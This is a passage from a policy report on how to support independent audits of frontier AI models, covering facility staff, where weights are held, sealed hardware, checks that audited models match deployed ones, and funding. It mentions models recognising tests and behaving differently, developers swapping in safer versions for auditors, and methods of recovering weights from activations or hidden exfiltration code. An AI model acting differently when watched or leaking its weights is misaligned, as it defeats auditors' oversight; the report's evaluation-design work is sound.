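Staff who contribute enough expect to become co-authors. At ESRF, a team that needs a staff scientist's help throughout should agree on it well before the experiment. Under the usual terms, the scientist helps to interpret the results, becomes a co-author and approves the final paper. Elettra, an Italian X-ray source, has looser terms. Under its *Recommended authorship and acknowledgement policy*, authors should offer co-authorship "when appropriate" to staff who contributed substantially, and otherwise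 describe their help in the acknowledgements.

Under the *User Publication Policy* (2018) of European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, the facility's leading scientist and the local contact identify everyone who contributed significantly, and the visiting team's leader then agrees the list of names with the leading scientist. In *Acknowledging the beamline*, the Australian Synchrotron asks that staff have the chance to help draft the part of the paper that concerns them, and to give it final approval.

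### At a supercomputing centre

Supercomputing centres publish more about user support because they report on it every year to the US Department of Energy. The figures below for Oak Ridge's centre (OLCF) come from *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025), and those for Argonne's (ALCF) come from its *2024 Operational Assessment Report*.

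| In 2024 | OLCF | ALCF |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,072 | More than 2,000 |
| Support requests | 3,562 | 6,651 |
| Requests addressed within three working days | 97% | 93.1% |
| Training events | 40 | 22 |
| Users' overall rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Both centres count a request as addressed if staff have told the user about the problem and are working on it, even if they haven't solved it yet. Most requests are routine. About three quarters of requests at ALCF concerned accounts, access or allocations, and only 6 percent concerned software, compilers, libraries, debugging or performance.

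The centres assign computational scientists to large projects to provide the more demanding help. One at OLCF became a co-leader of the project. Another had worked with the same team every week for more than four years. At ALCF, staff helped a cancer-screening research group rewrite its model in another programming language. The new version ran about twice as fast on an ordinary processor, and about 36 times faster again on four GPUs. The centres chose these examples, but they show how much a good engineer can help a team that knows its subject but not the machine.

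A project with a year of machine time can wait three days for staff to answer a question. Apollo Research had three days in total with GPT-6 Astra, so a facility for auditors would have to answer much faster. During training events, ALCF staff already answer questions over Slack, usually within an hour.

### The same work in an audit

An audit needs at least four kinds of engineering, and a mistake in any of them can produce a wrong answer about the model.

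| Work | What the engineer does | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a very large model | Spreads the weights over eight or more chips, runs enough copies and divides the requests among them | A badly compressed copy behaves differently from the model that the claim is about |
| Extracting activations | Changes the serving software so that it saves the chosen layers | The auditor studies the wrong layer, or fills the disks and has to start again |
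| Fixing test environments | Repairs crashing browsers, missing files and broken tools | A fault in the test looks like a lack of ability |
| Elicitation | Tries prompts, tools, agent programs and token limits | The auditor misses a dangerous capability |

Facility staff could do much of the first three jobs without affecting the auditor's judgement. ALCF has started serving models, and its 2025 annual report announces a service that gives researchers direct access to large language models on ALCF's own machines. One machine listed in ALCF's *Science 2025* (2025) has 64 recent Nvidia chips with 11.5 terabytes of memory between them, enough for several copies of a model with a trillion parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, has software for working with activations in open-weight models.

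The biggest public machines would take more work to use. Aurora uses Intel GPUs and Frontier uses AMD GPUs, so an evaluator whose software was written for Nvidia chips might need help like the cancer group's before running anything.

Elicitation is different, because the choice of prompt or token limit can determine the result. A staff engineer who makes that choice has done part of the audit. ESRF's distinction between support and collaboration would work well here. Staff could explain which agent programs run well on the machine. But anyone who spends a week trying to draw out a hidden ability should join the audit team by prior agreement and be named in the audit's report.

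Support staff would most help subject experts who can't run large models themselves. METR and AISI already employ people who can do this work, so support staff would save them time without changing what they can attempt. A group of virologists may be able to judge quickly whether a model's laboratory advice would work but not know how to run that model on 16 chips. Investigators who know how phone fraud works in Nairobi may have the same problem. A grant of GPU-hours alone is nearly useless to either group. The European code calls for engineering support but leaves the developer to supply the engineers.

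Shared staff would also save work, because one engineer could set up a model for ten teams that want to test it. But one setup mistake would then affect all ten audits, and their matching results would look like confirmation. Before testing starts, the staff should publish the settings and compare the model's outputs on a fixed set of questions with those of the developer's own version.

### When someone else runs the test

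A facility could spare small teams all the engineering by offering a mail-in service like ESRF's. The evaluator would send in tasks and get back transcripts and scores. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the evaluator would lose.

One study distinguishes control over a test's design (the harms, tasks, measures and scoring) from control over its infrastructure (the computing, data, funding and access to models). It used public documents to rate twelve African AI evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. It counted an evaluator as independent if the evaluator could choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval.

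| Project | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African team | African team | High |
| Lelapa AI (a small language model) | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African teams | Outsiders | Partial |
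| Kenya in the 2025 joint test of agents | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Kenya in the 2025 multilingual joint test | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |

The other four projects don't fit the scale. Two reviewed published work without running a model, and two had no African author in a design or analysis role.

Independence did not require much hardware. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 GPU-hours on high-end chips, worth roughly $50 at the H100 price used earlier. But Sunbird trained its own models, and the South African universities behind SAfriSenti adapted existing ones, so no developer could cut off their access. Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. The difference between "high" and "partial" may therefore be due as much to the kind of model as to who controlled the chips.

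One of the projects that Adan and colleagues left unrated is the best evidence that the obstacle can be something other than computing power. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda supplied fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study led from Barcelona, which ran entirely on a single consumer-grade GPU. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the paper records no African role in design, training or analysis. A bigger computer in Kampala would not have changed this, because the hospitals would have needed people who could do the analysis and a say in what the study investigated.

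### The international joint tests

Adan and colleagues then checked whether the same division of work appears among richer countries. The international network of government AI institutes has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and hacking in February 2025, and a test of agents in July 2025. Ten institutes took part in each of the first two and nine in the third, which gives 29 records. Seven of the pilot's records are blank because its report names only the three institutes that led it.

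In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the United Kingdom did so all three times. Among the others, Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran theirs in the test of agents.

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the first, its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the second, they also built ten new tasks, with tools, covering fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the leaders, only France's institute also contributed new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions, and the records don't show Kenyan staff running any model. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports.

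Canada did much the same job as Kenya, translating, labelling and analysing answers in Cantonese and Farsi. It has no recorded model runs either, so poverty does not explain Kenya's lack of them. Both countries may have preferred that role. Public documents can't show whether they did, and Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out.

People who label answers are well placed to notice scoring errors. In the test of agents, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Control over the scoring doesn't clearly explain this pattern, because in the earlier exercise the worst language was Japanese, at 18.9 percent, even though Japan was one of the leaders. Adan and colleagues also say that their records can't show a causal link.

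Their main finding needs more caution. They report that control over design alone never gave an evaluator more than partial independence. They concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into their definitions, because being able to run and repeat tests is part of what they mean by independence. But their scale also rates a team "partial" if somebody else can withdraw its infrastructure, and only a team that controls execution can rate "high", so no project that controlled design alone could have scored above "partial", whatever had happened to it.

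The study is still useful as a record of how often evaluators end up in this position, and a practical argument supports its conclusion without relying on a rating scale. If a model refuses one of Kenya's phishing tasks, a team with direct access to the model can reword the task and find out the same afternoon whether the model still refuses. Wording can matter a great deal, as it did when Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra a longer instruction. A team that has sent its tasks to Singapore sees the refusal in a table some weeks later and has to ask for another run.

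Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly known dedicated computing resources. This makes it a nearly ideal user of a shared facility, provided the facility lets it do more than submit tasks.

### Rules for the support staff

Staff should answer to the facility, not the developer, so the facility should hire them, pay them and decide their promotions. At Oak Ridge, engineers from HPE and AMD, the companies behind the Frontier supercomputer and its chips, join the centre's staff at help sessions. This is harmless because the people they help aren't checking AMD's claims. If an AI developer's engineer helped auditors in the same way, the engineer would see the tests before they ran.

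The developer's engineers know things that nobody else does, such as which settings the model needs to run properly. Facility staff could ask them about these in writing, without describing the test, and publish the exchange after the audit.

Recent and prospective jobs are a harder problem. An engineer who can serve a frontier model could probably earn far more at OpenAI or Anthropic, and may hope to work there. Bak-Coleman's complaint that the AEF-1 standard overlooks recent jobs and pending offers applies equally to support staff. They should declare both, and should not work on audits of any company they name.

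The facility's managers may feel some pressure too, since they will want the developer's next model. Whoever negotiates for that model should have no authority over the staff helping to audit the current one. Separating these roles reduces the pressure but can't remove it.

**Evaluators should be able to launch and repeat runs themselves.** Adan and colleagues ask that each participant in a joint test get direct access to computing and the model, not only access through the leader's platform. They also want each participant to lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and to keep using the tasks and tools it helped to build. ESRF's ordinary practice, in which staff prepare and explain the machine before visitors take over, is a good example of how to provide direct access.

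At an AI facility, the evaluator would start, stop and change runs without asking anyone. The staff would keep the same weights, software and settings in place until the evaluator had published, so that the evaluator could check a surprising result. The system would log every run, including failures, and the log would also stop an evaluator from quietly reporting only its most dramatic attempt.

Mail-in testing would remain useful for repeating an approved test on each new version of a model. An evaluator that prefers it should be free to choose it, and the published report should state that it did. A sentence saying so would have answered the question about Canada.

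Written rules should limit what facility staff may see and report. To keep a run going, an engineer needs to see its size, the load on the chips and the error messages. The prompts, transcripts and scores can stay hidden. If a repair requires reading a transcript, the evaluator can grant access to it for a few hours, and the system can record who opened it. Staff should not tell the developer what an evaluator is testing or how the test is going.

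An exception for emergencies is necessary because a facility that runs hacking tests could have an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Staff must be able to stop such a run at once and warn anyone whose systems it has reached. They should then give the evaluator a written reason, which the evaluator may publish. Otherwise, a nervous manager could end an unwelcome test by calling it unsafe.

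Audits should not adopt the crystallography custom of letting facility staff approve the final paper. The custom protects scientists from having their names on a mistake, but in an audit it would give a facility employee a veto over the findings. Support staff could instead write and sign a short account of how they served the model and what broke, and the evaluator would publish it unchanged beside its own conclusions.

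## Where the weights are kept

An evaluator can start and repeat runs freely only on a machine that has the model's weights. A closed-weight model belongs to the company that the evaluator is checking, and the company loses control of it if anyone copies the weights. The situation is different in chemistry and astronomy, where a chemist brings a sample to an X-ray source and takes it home afterwards, and nobody owns the galaxies that astronomers observe.

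A connection of ten gigabits per second can copy the weights of a model the size of Kimi K2, about 1,000 gigabytes, in about 13 minutes. The owner can't undo a leak, because the copies keep working. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone then posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure.

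A developer can also change its model between two tests, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Four arrangements for an audit divide these risks differently.

| Where the model runs | What the evaluator can do | What could leak | Who needs to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on a public machine | Anything the machine allows, including retraining | The evaluator's tests, to the machine's operator | The operator |
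| Closed weights on the developer's machines | Whatever the developer permits | The evaluator's tests, to the developer | The developer |
| A cloud partition or secured government site | Most things, out of the developer's sight | The weights | The site's operator and staff |
| Sealed hardware | Run code that both sides have approved | Whatever the approved code sends out | The chip's maker and the people who checked the code |

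### What developers risk

Hurel and colleagues developed their list of risks through workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Google, which develops the Gemini models, supported the project. The experts considered only closed-weight models. The table gives some of the ratings of how much each kind of access would contribute to each risk.

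| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Hosting machines | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

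Even queries carry some risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

The ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, show how much an attacker would gain from each kind of access, but not how likely an evaluator is to become an attacker or let one in. Most of the real cases in the RUSI report involve rivals, employees, contractors or criminals, and the LLaMA leak is the only one that began with a developer giving researchers a model.

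The rating for reading internals also combines weights with activations, which makes it less useful for planning an audit. An evaluator who can download the weights can steal the model in minutes, but stealing it is much harder for someone who can only run probes on a server that holds the weights.

### Open weights on a public machine

The weights of an open-weight model are public, so nobody can steal them and an evaluator needs no permission to test the model. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and estimated that its abilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It was therefore still a frontier model by Brundage and colleagues' definition.

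The center also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, according to NIST, the center's parent agency. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI in July is a less clear example. Moonshot released the model's weights only later, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so the evaluators may have used Moonshot's interface or an early copy. They gave the model a foothold in a simulated company network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Now that the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can repeat the test, and anyone can try to remove the model's safeguards.

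**The National Deep Inference Fabric** (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs in partnership with the University of Illinois, lets many researchers study the internals of one hosted copy of a model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a few lines of code that pick out a point inside the model and specify what to record or change there. A program called NNsight converts these lines into a graph, a list of operations with the points where they attach to the model's own computation, and sends it to NDIF to run. The server already has the model loaded. It carries out the operations as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

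In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to a high value. The model continues with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". On an ordinary supercomputer, each team would have to load its own copy of the model to try this. NDIF's server runs experiments from several users together on one loaded copy, and a single experiment may take only a fraction of a second.

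NDIF is running and free to use. Its computing is open to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, while anyone can run NNsight on their own machine. A team in Nairobi could therefore use the hosted models if it had a partner at an American university. The US National Science Foundation awarded the project $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

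The largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* displays is Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024. NDIF also hosts versions of DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. These models are too old to count as frontier models now. The hardware may be part of the reason. An unofficial copy of the project's home page from June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists only one server with eight H200 chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running the model, specifies eight H200s for the full version, so a server of that size could not hold both the full R1 and Llama 3.1 405B at once.

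Better hosting could still help a good deal. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent. Anyone could download more capable models, so the team suspects that engineering and computing problems kept researchers from using them.

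NDIF's operators could in principle see an evaluator's prompts and code, but they have no product to protect. The evaluator also relies on the operators to load the right weights, uncompressed.

### Closed weights on the developer's machines

A developer could run a server like NDIF's for its own closed-weight model. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without getting the weights.

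Such an interface needs limits on what an evaluator may save. At many points, a model multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to get another list, *y*. These lists are called activations. In Kimi K2, *x* often contains 7,168 numbers. If an evaluator saves *x* and *y* for 7,168 inputs, none of which is a linear combination of the others, those pairs determine every weight in the table. Rounding would make the recovered weights slightly inexact, but a thief could repeat the process for other tables. A developer can prevent this by returning a probe's score instead of the raw activations, or by limiting how many activations leave the server and from which points in the model.

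With limits like these, the developer risks little, but the evaluator risks more because the developer's machines receive every prompt. The evaluator also has to trust that the answers came from the right model. Goyal and colleagues' swapped-answer experiment shows how hard it is to detect a substitution from a model's decisions alone.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on access rights before an assessment begins. This makes it harder for the developer to restrict access when the evaluator follows up a worrying finding, and lets the developer prepare safeguards for each system it opens. The paper also favours logs and automatic alerts, which can reveal when an evaluator accesses systems outside the agreement.

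Developers may want to monitor an evaluation as it happens, which could require the evaluator to reveal a lot about its methods, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review evaluators' query patterns to catch attempts to copy a model's abilities. That review would also show developers what the evaluators suspect.

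One compromise is to record which systems an evaluator opened and how much data left them, but not the prompts. A neutral party could hold the full record and open it only if there were evidence of theft.

### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Commission can now order a developer to give access. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft rules of March 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission adopted them with some changes on 20 July, and they came into force on 10 August.

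The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model's weights, source code and the machines that host it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs, and to get any access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

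The Commission may also set a minimum throughput, which is directly relevant to evaluators' complaints about rate limits. In the earlier example of 30,000 rollouts of 300,000 tokens each, the Commission's evaluators would need about 15,000 tokens a second to finish in a week, and the Commission could specify that rate in its decision.

The Commission can tell a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. The draft would also have let it order the developer to remove logging measures, but the final text mentions only disabling them. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, Uuk (2026) supports this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour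 to them.

This is a sound reason for the power, but if the weights leaked during an evaluation without logs, investigators would have less evidence of who took them. The Commission would also need a way to confirm that the logging was off, since the developer runs the machines. The Commission's right to inspect those machines should help, if it appoints experts who know where to look.

Uuk also wanted the rules to mention versions of a model without safeguards, because tests of the finished product can miss abilities that the safeguards hide. The final article on access doesn't mention these versions. Experts with the weights, or with a senior engineer's access, could probably get one anyway, but a developer might dispute this.

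These powers belong to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints, so METR or Apollo Research can't use them on their own initiative. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject experts with such contracts, which is fortunate because the evaluators who know frontier models best have mostly learned about them under agreements with developers. The final version requires experts to declare their interests, a requirement that Uuk had complained was missing from the draft.

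### A cloud partition or a government site

The Commission's experts could examine the weights where the developer keeps them. Alternatively, they could examine a copy held somewhere the developer doesn't control, such as a locked-off part of a cloud provider's data centre or a secured government machine. Evaluators could then retrain the model and keep their prompts private.

DeltaAI, a public machine at the University of Illinois, gives an idea of the size required. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, it has 608 H100 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, in 152 nodes of four. The table applies the earlier memory figures to DeltaAI, using two bytes per parameter for running a model and 16 for full fine-tuning.

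| Work | Nodes needed | Share of DeltaAI |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a trillion-parameter model | 6 | 4% |
| 23 copies, for 30,000 one-hour rollouts in a week | 138 | 91% |
| Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model | 42 | 28% |
| One copy of a five-trillion-parameter model | 27 | 18% |
| Full fine-tuning of a five-trillion-parameter model | 209 | More than the whole machine |

The figure of 23 copies again assumes that each copy handles eight rollouts at a time. A machine of this size could therefore run most tests of a trillion-parameter model, though the largest tests would leave little capacity for other users. It could not fully fine-tune a much larger model.

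Security is a bigger obstacle than size. DeltaAI shares two of its file systems with Delta, a neighbouring machine. This suits open research, but a developer would be unlikely to accept it for weights worth billions of dollars. A partition for closed-weight models would need its own storage and network, and staff who had passed security checks.

The network can be made deliberately slow. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, include bandwidth limits among their safeguards against large thefts. Bandwidth limits suit an audit because its text takes up far less space than the weights. At about four bytes per token, the nine billion tokens of the 30,000 rollouts fill 36 gigabytes. Over a connection of ten megabits per second, the text would take eight hours to transfer, while 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take more than nine days. Capping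 the audit's total outbound data at 100 gigabytes would let out all of the text but at most a tenth of the weights.

However, auditors would have to analyse activations inside the site, because the activations from a billion tokens of Kimi K2 would take 22 years to send over that connection.

Tlaie and Farrell grade possible attackers on five levels, from hobbyists to well-funded state campaigns. A site that held several companies' models would attract the most capable attackers, and it would also need protection from its own people. The dangers Tlaie and Farrell describe include an evaluator who stores a password carelessly and an angry contractor who leaks information. The site could reduce the damage from a breach by holding one model at a time and destroying its copy after each audit, while keeping enough of a record for another team to request the same version later.

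A cloud provider already has guards, chips and engineers, but it may not be neutral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses and also develop models. A government site avoids that conflict, but an American developer may not want its weights on a machine in Paris or Beijing, and the US government may not allow it. Tlaie and Farrell expect states to resist foreign inspections for fear of espionage, and note that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They judge mandatory on-site evaluations unfeasible for now and propose voluntary ones in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic began something similar in late 2026.

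The model may also need work before it runs at a new site. Google serves Gemini on chips it designed itself, so moving it to Nvidia chips would require engineering work and then checking that the model still behaved the same way.

An isolated site makes it harder to study a model that can recognise tests, because a model without internet access or real customers has more clues that its surroundings are artificial. GPT-6 Astra often mentioned in Apollo Research's tests that it might be in a test, and isolation could make that more common. But evaluators with the weights can try to find the pattern of activations linked to this suspicion, weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A developer can combine this method with realistic tests more easily than a government site can, because it has both the weights and records of ordinary use.

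### Sealed hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. It could let a developer lend its weights without showing them to anyone, and let an evaluator use its tests without showing them to the developer:

1. The two sides agree on the code that will run, and each computes its hash, the short string that changes if anyone alters the file.
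2. The chip loads the code, computes the hash itself and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it sends the key that unlocks its encrypted weights.
4. The evaluator makes the same check and sends encrypted tasks.
5. The chip unlocks the weights and the tasks inside the protected area, runs the test and sends out only the agreed results.
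6. The chip signs a record with the hashes of the weights, code, tasks and results.

Neither side then has to trust the other's account of what ran, but both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which makes its money by selling chips to AI developers. They also have to trust the agreed code. If someone hides an instruction in it that slowly copies the weights into the results, the chip will run that instruction and still certify that the agreed code ran.

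Physical location also matters because someone with physical access to the machine may be able to infer secrets by measuring its power use or the timing of its operations. Tlaie and Farrell associate this kind of attack with the best-equipped states. Keeping the machine at a site that belongs to neither party would make the attack harder for both.

In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising way to keep both sides' data private, but said it was unknown whether such hardware could handle models with billions of parameters. Hurel and colleagues recommended it in May 2026 as a protection against theft, without evidence of how well it works for the largest models. Serving a trillion-parameter model takes many chips, so the links between them also need protection.

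The alternatives are further from practical use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from usable with modern language models. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a model passed a stated test without revealing the model, but no one has yet shown that they work for models of this size.

Sealed hardware suits a test that an auditor will run repeatedly without changes, such as the same 200 hacking tasks on each new version. It is poorly suited to exploration, because an investigator who notices something odd would have to wait for the developer to read and approve a new script before running it. The two sides could approve a general tool like NNsight once, with fixed limits on what it can send out, so that investigators could change their questions without a new review.

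### Checking that the tested model is the one on sale

Wherever an audit takes place, readers need to know that its conclusions apply to the model customers use. Providers sometimes change a model without notice, and a dishonest developer could deliberately give auditors a safer version.

A good start is for the evaluator to compute and publish a hash of the weights it tests. Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking a hash or digital signature before an evaluation, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or cleaned-up model. If the developer later discloses the hash of the file on its servers, anyone can compare the two. But even a harmless change, such as storing the weights in a compressed form, produces a different hash. The developer would therefore have to list every version in use, and the auditor would have to test whether they behave alike.

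But a matching hash shows only that two files are the same, not that the servers answering customers use that file. An auditor can get evidence about this by buying access as an ordinary customer, in one of two ways.

The simpler way is to ask the public version and the audited copy the same short questions many times. Suppose the audited copy answers "yes" to a question half the time, and a different version does so 60 percent of the time. About 390 answers from each give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The answers can be one word long, so this costs very little, and asking a hundred different questions would reveal much smaller changes. Hurel and colleagues list this kind of behavioural fingerprinting as something an attacker might do to map a model, but it works just as well for an auditor.

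The other way makes fuller use of the audited weights. The auditor collects long answers from the public version, feeds them through the audited copy and records the probability it assigns to each word. These probabilities should be similar to those for the copy's own writing if the same model produced the answers, and will be lower on average if another model did. The auditor needs to know the instructions and settings that the public version used, and the result is harder to interpret if the developer hides the model's reasoning from customers.

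A developer could defeat both methods if it recognised the auditor's questions and sent them to the audited version. The auditor should therefore use accounts that the developer can't connect with the audit, mix the questions with ordinary work and repeat the check on different days. It is still easy to miss a different model that only a few customers receive. If the developer gives one to one account in a hundred, the auditor needs 299 randomly chosen accounts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected account.

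Sealed hardware would give stronger proof if developers used it to serve customers. The auditor could send a server a random number, and the server's chip would sign it together with the hash of the weights in its memory. The random number stops the developer from replaying an old signature. A regulator could require such a reply from any server at any time. However, every server would need suitable chips, and the check would have to cover the software that routes customers' requests.

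An auditor also needs the instructions, filters and tools that a product uses with the weights. Two products can have identical weights, yet one may be much safer than the other because these settings differ. The published record should list the settings alongside the hash, with the dates the auditor checked them.

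## Who pays, and whether auditors should get machine time or money

A funder could give evaluators money to rent their own machines instead of giving them machine time. Astronomers can't buy time on the Webb telescope, so a panel has to allocate it, but cloud companies rent chips by the hour. An evaluator with a credit card can have eight H100s running the same day for about $20 an hour. Anyone who proposes a public facility has to explain what it would add.

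### The case for money

Giving auditors money is faster than giving them machine time. INCITE takes nearly nine months from its call for proposals to first use, whereas an evaluator who already has a grant can rent chips on the day a developer provides a model. A grant also requires no new institution.

Auditors can also spend money on things other than chips, such as the unpublished software flaws EquiStamp would have needed for its harder hacking benchmark, or the engineers some groups of experts lack.

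Some grants of this kind have already worked. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, the charitable funder's 2023 call for tests of AI agents paid for several benchmarks that evaluators later used to test models before release. The British and American government institutes used two of them, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes already had access to the models, so the grants only had to pay for developing the tests.

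Paying auditors a fixed cash fee gives them a reason to test less. Suppose an auditor receives $200,000 for an audit and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. At $1.84 each, 30,000 rollouts cost about $55,000 and 3,000 cost about $5,500. The auditor keeps almost $50,000 more by running the smaller test, and a casual reader would see little difference between a clean result from that test and one from the larger test.

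A voucher that the auditor can spend only on computing removes that temptation. The auditor would choose the provider, and the funder would see how much computing the audit used.

### What a facility adds

A facility might get computing more cheaply by owning chips than by renting them, but only if it keeps them busy. Renting one H100 around the clock at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900 a year. If owning and running the same chip cost $11,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, owning would be cheaper once the chip was in use more than half the time. Audits come in bursts around releases, so a machine used only for audits could easily be in use less than that. A reserved share of a larger public machine is probably a better choice, because other users' jobs can run between audits.

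A facility also protects auditors from a shortage. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that computing for frontier models will stay scarce, citing Anthropic's search for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. If rental prices doubled, a cash grant would buy half as many GPU-hours, while an allocation of machine time would still provide the same number. If prices fell, the grant would buy more GPU-hours and the allocation would not grow. A facility's chips also age.

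Security is a stronger argument. A developer is unlikely to send its weights to a small nonprofit's rented chips. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of the organisation's keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Open Philanthropy warned that rising security requirements would make outside access harder. A facility could go through a developer's security checks once and then host many evaluators, who would also share its staff and tools.

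A developer can also cut off an auditor's free credits, but not its access to a public machine. Rented chips are almost as well protected, unless the cloud company renting them out also develops the model being tested.

Neither money nor machine time gives an evaluator access to a model that the developer won't share. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model to only a few selected companies because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI then restricted a similar model. Leicht, writing about customers and countries, expects more releases of this kind, but a well-funded evaluator would have had the same difficulty getting access.

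Money suits tests run through an interface, work on open-weight models, and salaries. Allocated machine time makes most sense for work on closed weights at a secure site and for tests that need hundreds of chips for a week.

### Where the money comes from

**Philanthropy** pays for much of the best-known work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A tenth of the $71 million would rent 2.84 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.79 million in the hypothetical public reserve described earlier.

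Few other evaluators can raise sums like that, and charitable funders change their priorities. Open Philanthropy's later call for proposals covered better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators, but it closed in April 2025. Applicants could still try its general AI policy programme.

**Governments** mostly fund whole institutes. Brundage and colleagues say that the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, and that its American counterpart has far less. The £66 million covers everything the institute does, so it doesn't show how much it spends on computing.

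An early draft of US legislation, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the American institute, CAISI, through fiscal year 2029, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and the bill that replaced the draft did not include the authorisation.

Public computing programmes such as NAIRR award machine time instead of cash. California may add another. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, created a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and set a January 2027 deadline for its report. The law did not itself fund any machines.

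In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic partners, announced the AI Safety Fund, a voluntary fund of more than $10 million. Evaluators who take its grants depend on companies continuing to give, though not on any single company.

The table shows how many times each of these sums would pay for the most demanding test in the earlier examples. That test runs 30,000 one-hour rollouts in a week on a trillion-parameter model and costs about $155,000 in rented chips.

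| Source | Sum | Tests it would buy if all of it went on chips |
|---|---|---|
| METR's commitments | $71 million, raised in six months | 459 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | About 555, at $1.30 to the pound |
| Draft authorisation for CAISI | $100 million a year | 647 |
| AI Safety Fund at its launch | $10 million | 65 |

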